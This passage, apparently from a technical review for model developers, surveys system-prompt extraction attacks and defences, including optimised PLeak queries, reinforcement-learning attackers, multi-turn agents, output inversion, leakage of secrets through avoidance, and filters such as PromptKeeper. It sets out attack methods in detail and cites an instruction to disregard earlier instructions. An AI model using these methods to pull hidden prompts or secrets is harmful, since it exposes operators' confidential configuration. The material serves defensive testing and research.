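Combining attacks can raise or lower the rating. Combining the guess with an instruction to disregard earlier instructions raised it from 7.21 to 8.43, although that instruction achieved only 4.83 without the guess. Combining the guess with a fake finished answer lowered the rating from 7.21 to 5.42. The effects also differ by model, since the guess made no difference on Llama 2. A test should include both single attacks and combinations, because it is hard to predict which will work best.

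This attack matters particularly for a leak penalty, which may teach the model to avoid only the start of its prompt. Because the developer knows the true text, they can run a harder version than any outsider could. They supply correct words from a random point in the prompt and measure how often the model continues the text. Nell's customers can guess "You are Nell" because she tells them her name, but they are unlikely to guess the middle of her third rule. If the model resists continuing from the correct words, the guessed opening should fail too.

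### Queries optimised on a substitute model

An attacker can also leave the writing to a computer. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLEAK*, searched for queries that make a model recite its system prompt. The attacker can't see the target model's parameters, so the search uses a substitute model that the attacker runs locally, together with a set *D* of sample system prompts. For each sample prompt *s*, the substitute model reads *s* followed by the query *q*. The search looks for the query that makes the recital as probable as possible:

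$$\min_{q}\; -\sum_{s\in D}\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s|}\log p_\theta(s_t\mid s,q,s_{<t})$$

This is the cross-entropy on the system prompt's words, computed from the copy probabilities defined earlier. A leak penalty is meant to lower those probabilities by changing the parameters θ, whereas PLeak raises them by changing the query and keeps θ fixed.

The number of possible queries is enormous, so Hui and colleagues search in stages. They first look for a query that makes the substitute output only the first few tokens of each sample prompt, then lengthen the target until it covers the whole text. At each stage, the program uses the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if each token in the query were replaced with a different one. It tries the most promising replacements and stops when the loss no longer falls.

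The attacker then sends several of the resulting queries to the real service and keeps the text that the answers share, because the true system prompt should be the same in every answer, while errors and additions usually vary. The attacker can also use the reversible transformations mentioned earlier to get past an output filter.

Hui and colleagues tested their extraction attack on 50 applications on Poe, a platform where developers publish chatbots. They reported that it reconstructed the exact system prompt for 68% of the applications, compared with 20% for handwritten queries and 18% for optimised attacks adapted from jailbreaking.

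Later studies disagree about how strong PLeak is. On Llama 3 8B, *You Can’t Steal Nothing* gave PLeak a leak rating of 7.53 when it combined several answers, but only 3.57 with a single query. Nie and colleagues found it almost useless on Llama 3.1 and suggested that it did worse than in the original results because the models were newer. The studies also used different scores and did not all generate queries the same way. A low PLeak score on a trained model is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the same queries succeed on the original model.

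A developer has the trained model's parameters and can run the search directly on it, which gives the attack more information than most real attackers have. In *You Can't Steal Nothing*, using the target model as its own substitute raised the rating only slightly, from 7.53 to 7.81 on Llama 3 and from 7.19 to 7.63 on Mistral. But those models had not been trained against extraction. After such training, searching on the trained model instead of an untrained relative could make a much larger difference.

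### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Nie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write the attacks. The attacker sends a message to the target and earns a reward based on how closely the answer matches the true system prompt. The reward depends mainly on word-level edit distance, the number of word changes needed to turn one text into another. A partial leak therefore earns a partial reward, so the attacker gets feedback as it comes closer to the full prompt.

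To keep the attacker from repeating one successful message, Nie and colleagues made its choice of opening words more random and added a bonus for successful attacks that differed from earlier ones. Removing the bonus lowered the average similarity between the extracted and real prompts by 10%. By their edit-distance measure, the finished attacker did best on five of the six models, with average similarities between 0.53 on Claude 3 Haiku and 0.81 on Mistral 7B.

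They then used the attacks to train a defence. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer the attacker's messages with one fixed refusal, and generated new attacks against the result with all four automated methods. The figures are average similarities on the test prompts:

| Attack | Original model | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised queries (PLeak) | 0.084 | 0.127 |
| Mutations of known attacks | 0.252 | 0.063 |
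| GPT-4o revising its own attempts | 0.615 | 0.155 |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 0.718 | 0.063 |

This is the most encouraging result for refusal training on whole system prompts. The third row is particularly informative because the training data came from a different attacker. Evertz and colleagues found almost no protection against held-out attacks in an earlier experiment with Llama 2. Nie and colleagues trained on more varied attacks, but their held-out methods may also have produced messages that resembled the training attacks. They did not separately test encoded requests or guessed openings.

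The fall from 0.718 to 0.063 may also overstate the protection. If a model refuses nearly everything, almost every attempt gets the same low reward, and the new attacker has little to learn from. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their training is unstable and sometimes fails. A developer could give the attacker a better chance by starting with the one that already succeeded against the original model. The developer could also run the training several times and report the strongest attacker.

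There is also no evidence on over-refusal. Nie and colleagues tested the defended model on sentiment classification, reading questions and school mathematics. They did not test harmless questions that resemble extraction attempts, where a model trained to give one fixed refusal is most likely to refuse by mistake.

Another of their experiments shows that fixed attacks can make a defense look stronger than it is. They put PromptGuard, a separate model that screens messages, in front of 12 applications in OpenAI's GPT Store. PromptGuard reduced the success rate of handwritten requests from 75% of the applications to zero, but the trained attacker's messages succeeded on all 12 with or without it. Both attacks were counted as successful if human reviewers thought the extracted text was related to the application, which is a lenient standard.

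Nayan and colleagues provide a useful design for testing both held-out and adaptive attacks, although their defence is a filter that leaves the target model unchanged. They left each family of attacks out of training in turn and tested the filter on the missing family, where it caught 99.98% of attacks on average. They then let PLeak and the trained attacker adapt to the defended service's answers. Exact matches with the system prompt stayed at or below 1%, and partial matches at or below 9%.

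Those attackers could adapt to the answers, but they were not designed to exploit how the filter works. The filter connects similar messages within one session, so a fully adaptive test would have started with attackers who spread their messages across accounts or sessions. The paper excludes such attackers. For a model trained with a leak penalty, the equivalent would be an attacker who knows which types of copying the penalty covers and asks for a type it does not cover.

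### Agents that adapt over many turns

*Just Ask* runs the attack with a software agent that can hold a conversation and learn from it. The agent has 14 types of single message and 14 plans for longer conversations, such as starting with a small request and gradually asking for more. This list is fixed, but the agent changes how often it uses each item against a particular target.

The agent chooses the item *k* with the highest value of

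$$\bar r_k + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_k}}$$

where *r̄*_k is the item's success rate so far, *n*_k is the number of times the agent has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries and *c* is √2. The second term favours items that the agent has rarely tried. Suppose it has made 12 tries, ten with one item that succeeded six times and two with another that succeeded once. The values are about 1.30 and 2.08, so the agent tries the second item again.

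The benefit of this rule depends on the number of attempts. On Claude Sonnet 4, an agent that simply asked had a similarity of about 0.80 however many attempts it made. The full agent scored 0.76 with three attempts, 0.87 with five and 0.89 with ten, so a test that stopped after three would have wrongly ranked the simpler agent as the stronger attacker.

*Just Ask* also attacked five deployed assistants and obtained an average similarity of 0.703, compared with 0.606 for Raccoon's requests and 0.503 for PLeak. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding assistant, raised the average considerably with a score of 0.872, while the other four scored between 0.62 and 0.68. The true prompts of Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI are in their public source code. The other three assistants are closed, and it is unclear what text *Just Ask* compared their extractions with.

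Even when the original prompt is known, a similarity of 0.6 or 0.7 is hard to interpret without a baseline to compare it with. In tests by Li and colleagues, one older attack had an average sentence similarity of 62.57 out of 100 but recovered only 4.79% of the prompt's structural keywords, such as tool names and constraints. A text can evidently be similar to a system prompt while containing few of its specifics. Li and colleagues used a different embedding model, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in *Just Ask*.

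Li and colleagues' attack is better at recovering specifics. It starts from a template of the usual parts of a system prompt, such as a role, tools and an output format, and works on one part at a time. After each answer, a second model compares the answer with the current draft of the prompt, identifies what is missing and suggests the next question. Later questions include what the attacker has already recovered, so they look like a continuation of the conversation.

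| Attack on GPT-4o | Sentence similarity | Structural keywords recovered | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 49.8 | 16.5% | 18.3 |
| Guessed opening | 60.9 | 20.0% | 19.8 |
| Part-by-part attack | 75.1 | 30.9% | 16.5 |

The part-by-part attack recovered more of the content than the guessed-opening attack but less of the wording. A leak penalty on runs of copied words would probably do little against it, because the model mostly describes its instructions instead of reciting them. The developer should run at least one attack of this kind and score it by how much of the content it recovers.

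Li and colleagues tested an agent that browses the web by placing the attacker's text on a page the agent had to read, then looking for the leak in what the agent typed. A test limited to chat messages would miss leaks that happen this way.

People are still useful as adaptive attackers. OpenAI's test with 127 paid attackers, described earlier, gave no separate leak rate for system prompts, but a developer could use the same setup with extraction as the only task.

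### Trained defences and written instructions

The leak scores below come from different attacks and scales, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Source | Defence | Type | Leak score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Refusals of the trained attacker's messages | Trained | 0.718 → 0.063 |
| Nie and colleagues | StruQ, built against prompt injection | Trained | 0.569 → 0.501 |
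| *You Can’t Steal Nothing* | A reminder, an example attack or delimiters | Written | 8.43 → between 7.61 and 7.89, out of 10 |
| Sahu and colleagues | Rewritten system prompt, GPT-4.1-mini | Written | 96% → 63% |
| *Just Ask* | Simple instruction not to reveal the prompt | Written | 0.719 → 0.676 |
| *Just Ask* | Instruction describing the known attacks | Written | 0.719 → 0.587 |

The last two rows are averages over four models. The simple instruction reduced extraction quality by only 6.0%, compared with 18.4% for the instruction that described the attacks. It also increased the leak from Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.600 to 0.616, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

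Refusal training gives the largest reduction, but this doesn't show that training generally beats instructions. The result comes from one small open model, and the StruQ results show that training aimed at a related problem may hardly help. Nie and colleagues also tested SecAlign, another defence trained against prompt injection. Its scores were all below 0.1, but the model sometimes failed to follow ordinary instructions, which may partly explain the low scores.

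The hosted models in *Just Ask* have probably had some training against extraction, as OpenAI's work on the instruction hierarchy suggests. Only their developers can measure its effect, because outsiders can't compare the models with versions without that training.

### How many tries a test needs

A leak rate of 1% per try sounds low, but an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has a good chance of at least one success:

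$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 63\%$$

A test can easily miss a leak rate this low. If the true rate is 1%, 300 independent tries still have a 4.9% chance of producing no leak. A developer who sees no leak in 300 tries can therefore be about 95% confident only that the rate is below roughly 1%.

If a developer wants an attacker with 100 tries to have at most a 5% chance of success, the success rate per try must be about 0.05% or lower. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 5,800 tries without a leak. Developers can afford that many automated attacks, but not that many attempts by paid human testers.

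These calculations assume that every try has the same independent chance of success, which is rarely true. Imagine that 1% of system prompts leak on every try and the rest never do. The average leak rate is again 1%, but 100 tries at a randomly chosen prompt have only a 1% chance of extracting it, instead of 63%. A better method is to make 100 tries at each of many system prompts and report the share that leaked at least once.

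The number of system prompts limits how precise the result can be. A thousand tries on ten prompts provide very little evidence about how the model would handle an eleventh. Repeating a message also adds little at a very low temperature, where the model nearly always chooses the most likely token, because the answers will be almost identical. Evertz and colleagues used a very low temperature but drew a new system prompt and key for each try.

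A developer comparing two trained models needs about 750 independent tries on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between leak rates of 6% and 3%. Using the same system prompts and attacks for both models usually reduces this number, because some of the random variation then affects both equally.

When a developer tests many attack types, the one with the worst result also looks worse than it is, partly because of bad luck in the sample. The developer can correct for this by running that type again on new system prompts.

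### Checking an extraction without the true prompt

Researchers testing somebody else's product usually have to judge the extracted text without the original.

*Just Ask* checks whether the answers agree. It computes the embedding similarity between answers to repeated attacks of the same type, and between answers to different types of attack, then averages the two. An average of 0.7 or more counts as a successful extraction. By this standard, the agent succeeded on all 41 models it reached through a commercial service, and it needed only one request for 33 of them.

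Some evidence suggests that agreement indicates accuracy. In controlled tests with known prompts, the correlation between agreement and similarity to the true text was 0.94. The prompt extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the one its developer, xAI, had published. The prompt extracted from one of Claude Code's helper agents had a similarity of 0.94 to text that others had recovered from the program's files.

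However, a model can give consistent answers that do not come from a system prompt. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one, even when the agent tried different attacks. The researchers attribute this to training on other models' output. The agreement score could not detect these false answers because the models had learned them in training and repeated them consistently.

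The same problem may affect much of the headline result, which is success on all 41 models. The researchers classify 68% of the extractions as weak, containing only a basic identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest. A model could produce all this from its training, and when a customer uses a model directly through an API, there may be no operator's system prompt to extract. The result therefore shows that the models describe themselves consistently, but not that all of them revealed hidden text.

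An extracted prompt can also score high and still contain invented material. In one example from Li and colleagues, the true prompt sets up a bot that checks stock and reorders goods. The extracted version recovered every structural keyword and had a sentence similarity of 85, but it also listed duties that aren't in the original, such as checking supplier reliability and regulatory compliance. An attacker without the original couldn't easily tell these from the real instructions.

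A researcher could identify many false extractions by running the same attack on the product and on the underlying model without the product's system prompt, then disregarding any text that appears in both outputs. The remaining text is more likely to come from the operator, particularly if it includes exact tool names or unusual rules that the researcher can check against the product's behaviour.

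## Leaks that involve no copied text

A model can reveal what its system prompt says without repeating a word of it. A useful prompt changes the model's answers, and someone who reads enough of them can often infer the prompt's instructions. Refusal training and leak penalties mostly discourage the model from reciting its prompt, so a model could resist every extraction attack described so far and still reveal much of its prompt in ordinary conversation.

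### How much an answer can reveal

Mutual information measures how much one unknown quantity reveals about another. Write *S* for the system prompt, which the reader doesn't know, and *Y* for the model's answer to a given message:

$$I(S;Y)=\sum_{s,y}P(s,y)\,\log_2\frac{P(y\mid s)}{P(y)}$$

Here *P*(*y*) is the probability of an answer averaged over all the prompts the model might have. The result, in bits, is the average reduction in the reader's uncertainty about the prompt. It is zero only if the prompt has no effect on the probability of any answer.

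Suppose a rival company knows that Nell has one of two equally likely prompts. The Harbour prompt instructs her to recommend only Harbour pans, and the open prompt lets her recommend any brand. Asked for a frying pan, she names Harbour in 90% of answers under the Harbour prompt and in 30% under the open prompt. On average, a single answer provides 0.30 bits of information about which prompt she has, out of the 1 bit needed to be certain. Each answer that names Harbour triples the odds that she has the Harbour prompt.

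| Answers the rival has seen | Probability of the Harbour prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One, naming Harbour | 75% |
| Two, both naming Harbour | 90% |
| Three, all naming Harbour | 96% |
| Five, all naming Harbour | 99.6% |
| Five, four of them naming Harbour | 92% |

The rival never asked for the prompt, and Nell only did her job. But the rival already knew both candidate prompts and how Nell behaves under each, whereas real attackers usually have to find the candidates themselves. The experiments below differ greatly in how much of this information the attacker gets, which explains much of the difference in their results.

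### Reconstructing prompts from ordinary answers

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from the probabilities that Llama 2 gives to every possible next token. The second model recovered 26.6% of held-out prompts exactly from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 23.4% from its chat version. Most of the information about the prompt comes from the probabilities of unlikely tokens. When the researchers replaced one word in a passage with a synonym, the probabilities of the likely next words soon returned almost to normal, but small differences remained among the unlikely ones.

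These prompts had at most 64 tokens and included users' requests as well as system prompts. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities from a whole series of tokens. This raised exact recovery of coding prompts given to Llama 2 chat from 17% to 60%, although a lighter version of the method reached only 22% on Llama 3. An operator can make both attacks much harder by returning only text and not letting users adjust the probabilities of chosen tokens, because an attacker can use those adjustments to work out the hidden probabilities.

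The text of an assistant's answers can alone reveal a good deal about its system prompt. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) introduced output2prompt, which uses only answers to normal questions. They asked each assistant to describe itself, suggest questions, list situations where it would be useful and compare itself with ChatGPT, which gave them 64 short pieces of text per assistant. None of these questions gives an extraction filter grounds to block it. They then trained a small model on 25,000 synthetic system prompts and the matching answers, so that it could write a likely prompt for an assistant it had not seen.

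Reconstructions of synthetic prompts had an average embedding similarity to the originals of 98.1 out of 100. For 29 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, the average was 89.9, and GPT-4o judged about two thirds of the reconstructions likely to produce answers similar to those from the original prompts. The method also worked on answers from models not used in its training, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.

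The 89.9 is hard to interpret without a baseline, which Jiang and colleagues provide in their work on PromptKeeper. They ran output2prompt on Llama 3.1 8B with prompts from the same collection and got a similarity of 90.9. The similarity was still 83.0 when the model had no system prompt. Word overlap was 33.6 with the prompt and 22.0 without it. Most of both scores therefore reflects what any assistant's prompt looks like.

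Output2prompt recovers the gist of a prompt but rarely its wording, and it compresses long prompts. When the originals averaged 433 tokens, the reconstructions averaged 204. It also misses any instruction that did not affect the answers. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of a prompt that switches the assistant from historian to futurist when the user types a certain keyword. If the user never typed it, the reconstruction would contain only the historian. Nell's reference code would be safe for the same reason.

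*Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes a version of this attack that needs only five answers from the model and no trained inverter.

### A secret word in a story

Nell's brand rule affects what she recommends, so her recommendations reveal it. A secret can also affect unrelated answers. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) put a secret word such as "violin" in a model's system prompt, told the model not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

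The secret word never appeared in any story, but the reader often identified it from the story's setting and imagery. When the secret word was "lighthouse", for example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The right-hand column gives results for a stronger instruction, which told the model to avoid any theme or image associated with the word.

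| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid its associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

A score far below 50% is also a leak. When Opus was told to hide "patience", it wrote about a man smashing plates and driving too fast, so the reader picked the other story. An attacker who knows that the model avoids its secret can reverse the reader's choice. For GPT-5.4, the reversed choice would be right 91% of the time.

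The stronger instruction did help against a reader with no list of candidate words. Given up to 20 guesses, the reader named the word in 45 of 210 trials with the ordinary instruction and in only 2 of 210 with the stronger one. Avoidance therefore protects a secret much better when it could be almost anything than when it is on a short list.

Short jokes showed no leak, with scores close to chance, between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, so the joke couldn't reveal which of those 11 it had been given. Five-paragraph essays also scored close to chance for every model except Llama 4. Stories leave the model many more choices, and the secret can influence any of them.

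Holtzman and West conclude that all seven models leak. The evidence is strong for the five that scored above 60%, but weaker for GPT-5.4 under the ordinary instruction. DeepSeek scored exactly 50% when reading GPT-5.4's stories. Each secret was a single word in a nearly empty prompt, so there was unusually little other text to influence the stories. All the readers were language models, and there was no formal test on people.

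Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leak, but the 70-billion-parameter version scored 84%. The comparison suggested earlier, which uses a small open model, would therefore be a poor test for this kind of leak.

### Numbers that the model avoids

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that a model can reveal an exact secret number by avoiding it. They put a random number in the system prompt of eight proprietary models and told the models to keep it private. All eight refused every direct request for the number. The attacker then made ordinary requests, mostly for lists of random numbers, and gave the answers to a small model trained to guess the secret.

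The best attack recovered every two-digit secret number tested from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered 82% of four-digit numbers from Opus and 44% from Gemini. For eight-digit numbers, it got 41% of individual digits right on Gemini, compared with 10% by chance. At four digits or above, it never beat chance on Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.4 nano. These figures are the best case for an attacker, because the researchers picked the strongest combination of request and guessing method for each model.

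A model can leak a secret by avoiding it. Suppose the secret is a two-digit number, and the model picks numbers evenly from 00 to 99 but never writes the secret. After 1,000 numbers, the chance that any other value is still missing is only about 0.4%, so the one missing number is almost certainly the secret. Real models don't pick evenly, but an attacker can learn a model's habits by running it with secrets of their own.

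Fairoze and colleagues call this avoidance "suppression" and measured how strongly each model did it. Across the eight models, suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95. This mostly reflects the gap between models that leak and models that don't, and provides little evidence about the order among the leaky ones.

Changing the instruction gives better evidence, because the model stays the same. With a long, emphatic secrecy policy, the attack got 64% of digits right on Opus. With a one-line request for privacy, it got 5%, below chance. On GPT-5.4, accuracy fell from 62% to 17%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. The attack's accuracy on other numbers in the context stayed at chance, so it recovered the protected value specifically.

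Missing numbers can't be the whole explanation. In another test, the researchers used 178 real user requests and deleted every digit from the answers before analysing them. A classifier still identified a one-digit secret 61% of the time on Opus, compared with 10% by chance, from the general content of the text. On GPT-5.4, a classifier using only response length was right 41% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the secrets' labels as a control, no classifier did significantly better than chance.

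Facts about a user leaked too, though less reliably. The researchers gave Opus a random selection of facts about one invented person and asked it to write everyday texts such as emails. A trained classifier detected 64% of the facts that were in the context, but also wrongly reported 32% of those that weren't. A language model that looked for the facts in the text did much worse, detecting 8% and wrongly reporting 2%. Detecting whether a fact was in the context is similar to detecting whether a system prompt contains a particular rule.

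These attacks require the attacker to know which model the service uses and, in the number tests, how long the secret is. Training data for the four-digit attack on Opus cost about $5,000 at list prices, though the attacker could reuse the result against any service running the same model. The study did not try to recover free text, so it doesn't show that anyone could reconstruct a whole system prompt this way.

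### What avoidance means for a leak penalty

A leak penalty could make this problem worse. Unlikelihood training and NPO keep pushing the probability of the prompt's words towards zero, even below the rate at which those words would normally occur. If the effect spread beyond extraction attacks, Nell might stop writing "42" in recipes because that number appears in her reference code. This is an inference from results on written instructions, since neither Holtzman and West nor Fairoze and colleagues trained a model with a leak penalty. A penalty applied only to extraction attempts may not affect ordinary answers at all.

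If the inference is right, the target for a secret should be its normal probability instead of zero. The developer could make a second prompt *s′* that is identical except for a different secret, and penalise any difference between the two probabilities of the real secret's tokens *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on:

$$\sum_t\Big(\log p_\theta(k_t\mid s,u,k_{<t})-\log p_\theta(k_t\mid s',u,k_{<t})\Big)^2$$

Because of the square, the loss rises whether the model favours or avoids its secret. Fairoze and colleagues propose training that is similar in principle and makes the answers nearly independent of the protected value. They think this is feasible for a small set of possible values, such as digits, but see no clear way to do it for arbitrary text. A loss on the secret's tokens would also miss effects on the answers' length or subject matter, so the developer would need to run a trained classifier on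 the finished model to detect them.

### Detecting leaks by likelihood

PromptKeeper tests whether the system prompt influenced an answer, even if the answer copies none of its text. For each answer, it computes the average log-probability per token under the model with its system prompt. The operator has already collected typical values of this average for answers written with the prompt and answers written without it. A likelihood-ratio test then checks which group the new answer resembles. If it resembles the answers written without the prompt, the service sends it to the user. Otherwise, the service discards it and generates another from a dummy prompt, which has the same length and language as the real one but contains only generic instructions.

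If a service refuses when it suspects a leak, an attacker can confirm a guess by asking the model to repeat it. The dummy prompt avoids this problem. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with an assistant that had a 100-word limit. When the service blocked suspected leaks, it repeated wrong guesses but gave no reply to guesses near 100. With the dummy prompt, it repeated every guess.

The defence was tested on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with 79 real prompts. The table shows the word overlap, out of 100, between the true prompt and what the attacker obtained. The ordinary questions come from output2prompt.

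| Version | Llama, extraction attacks | Llama, ordinary questions | Mistral, extraction attacks | Mistral, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.3 | 33.6 | 59.2 | 37.2 |
| Added secrecy instruction | 55.6 | 31.5 | 56.6 | 34.3 |
| PromptKeeper | 13.2 | 24.5 | 16.7 | 27.8 |
| No system prompt | 12.6 | 22.0 | 16.2 | 21.5 |

PromptKeeper protected against extraction attacks almost as well as removing the prompt did. Jiang and colleagues describe its results on ordinary questions as also very close to that level, but this is too favorable, because about a fifth of the leak above the baseline remained on Llama and about two fifths on Mistral.

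The check takes very little computing time, but the model has to rewrite each flagged answer, at least in part. The operator also needs token probabilities, which many hosted models don't provide in full, and new reference values whenever the prompt changes. The dummy prompt could also mislead customers, for example by leading Nell to say that she doesn't favour a brand when a customer asks.

The biggest possible drawback is that the prompt loses its effect. The test treats normal answers written with the prompt as examples of leaks. At the paper's usual setting, it should let through only 5% of leaking answers, so, taken literally, it should also flag about 95% of normal answers that follow the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the defended models still followed their prompts well, as judged by GPT-4. Before relying on the defence, an operator should count how many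 ordinary answers the service rewrites.

### Could the likelihood gap serve as a leak penalty?

A developer could try to train away the influence that PromptKeeper detects. The natural penalty is the average gap between the log-probability of an answer with the prompt and without it:

$$G(u)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid s,u)}\left[\log_2\frac{p_\theta(y\mid s,u)}{p_\theta(y\mid u)}\right]$$

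The KL divergence between the model's answers with and without its prompt is closely related to the perplexity-drop reward described earlier, which measures how much easier an answer makes the secret to predict. Averaged over possible prompts, this divergence is at least as large as the mutual information between prompt and answer, so an average of zero would guarantee that the answer reveals nothing about the prompt.

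It would also leave the prompt with no effect, because Nell would answer just as she would without it. Suppose the model names Harbour in 30% of its answers about pans when it has no prompt. The table shows what happens as training pushes Nell towards that rate. The last column gives the number of answers needed for the average evidence to move the odds that she has her prompt from even to 99 to 1, counting only mentions of Harbour.

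| How often Nell names Harbour | Gap per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.15 bits | about 6 |
| 60% | 0.28 bits | about 24 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | about 200 |
| 30% | 0 | no number is enough |

At 40%, the operator has lost most of the rule's intended benefit, and a patient rival can still detect the rule. Allowing a small gap instead of none also leaves the rule detectable, because the evidence adds up over repeated answers.

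The penalty makes more sense if it applies only to extraction attempts. Even then, it shouldn't train Nell to respond as she would without the prompt. A model with no system prompt may truthfully say that it has no instructions, so training Nell to match it would teach her to deny having any. The model can instead honestly decline every explicit request for its prompt in the same words, whatever the prompt says, so that the refusal reveals nothing about which prompt it has. But this doesn't prevent leaks through answers to the ordinary questions that output2prompt uses, which Nell should still answer.

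### Wording, secrets and behaviour

Operators may want to protect the exact wording of a prompt, a secret inside it or the behaviour it produces. Only protecting the behaviour always conflicts with usefulness.

Many prompts can make Nell act the same way. Her answers need to depend on her rules, but they don't need to reveal the operator's wording. Training a model not to recite its prompt can therefore protect the wording without making the prompt less useful, provided the model can still quote other text when it should.

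A secret such as KESTREL-42 conflicts with usefulness only if Nell needs it for her work. If she doesn't, her answers could in principle be the same whatever the code is, though the results on hidden numbers show that current models may not manage this. Leaving the code out of the prompt achieves it. If Nell has to check codes that customers type in, each yes or no reveals a little about the code, and limiting the number of attempts in ordinary software would protect it better than training.

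Behaviour is different because users are meant to see it, and a rival can copy it without the prompt's text, as the copied system vector showed. An operator can slow copying by limiting how many answers each user gets, but no leak penalty can hide the behaviour without removing it.

A developer can test each of these separately by changing one part of the prompt at a time. One version states the same rules in different words, another has a different code, and a third allows any brand of pan. The developer then checks whether a classifier can tell each version from the original using only ordinary answers. It should do no better than chance on the first two. If it also does no better than chance on the third, Nell has stopped following the rule about pan brands.
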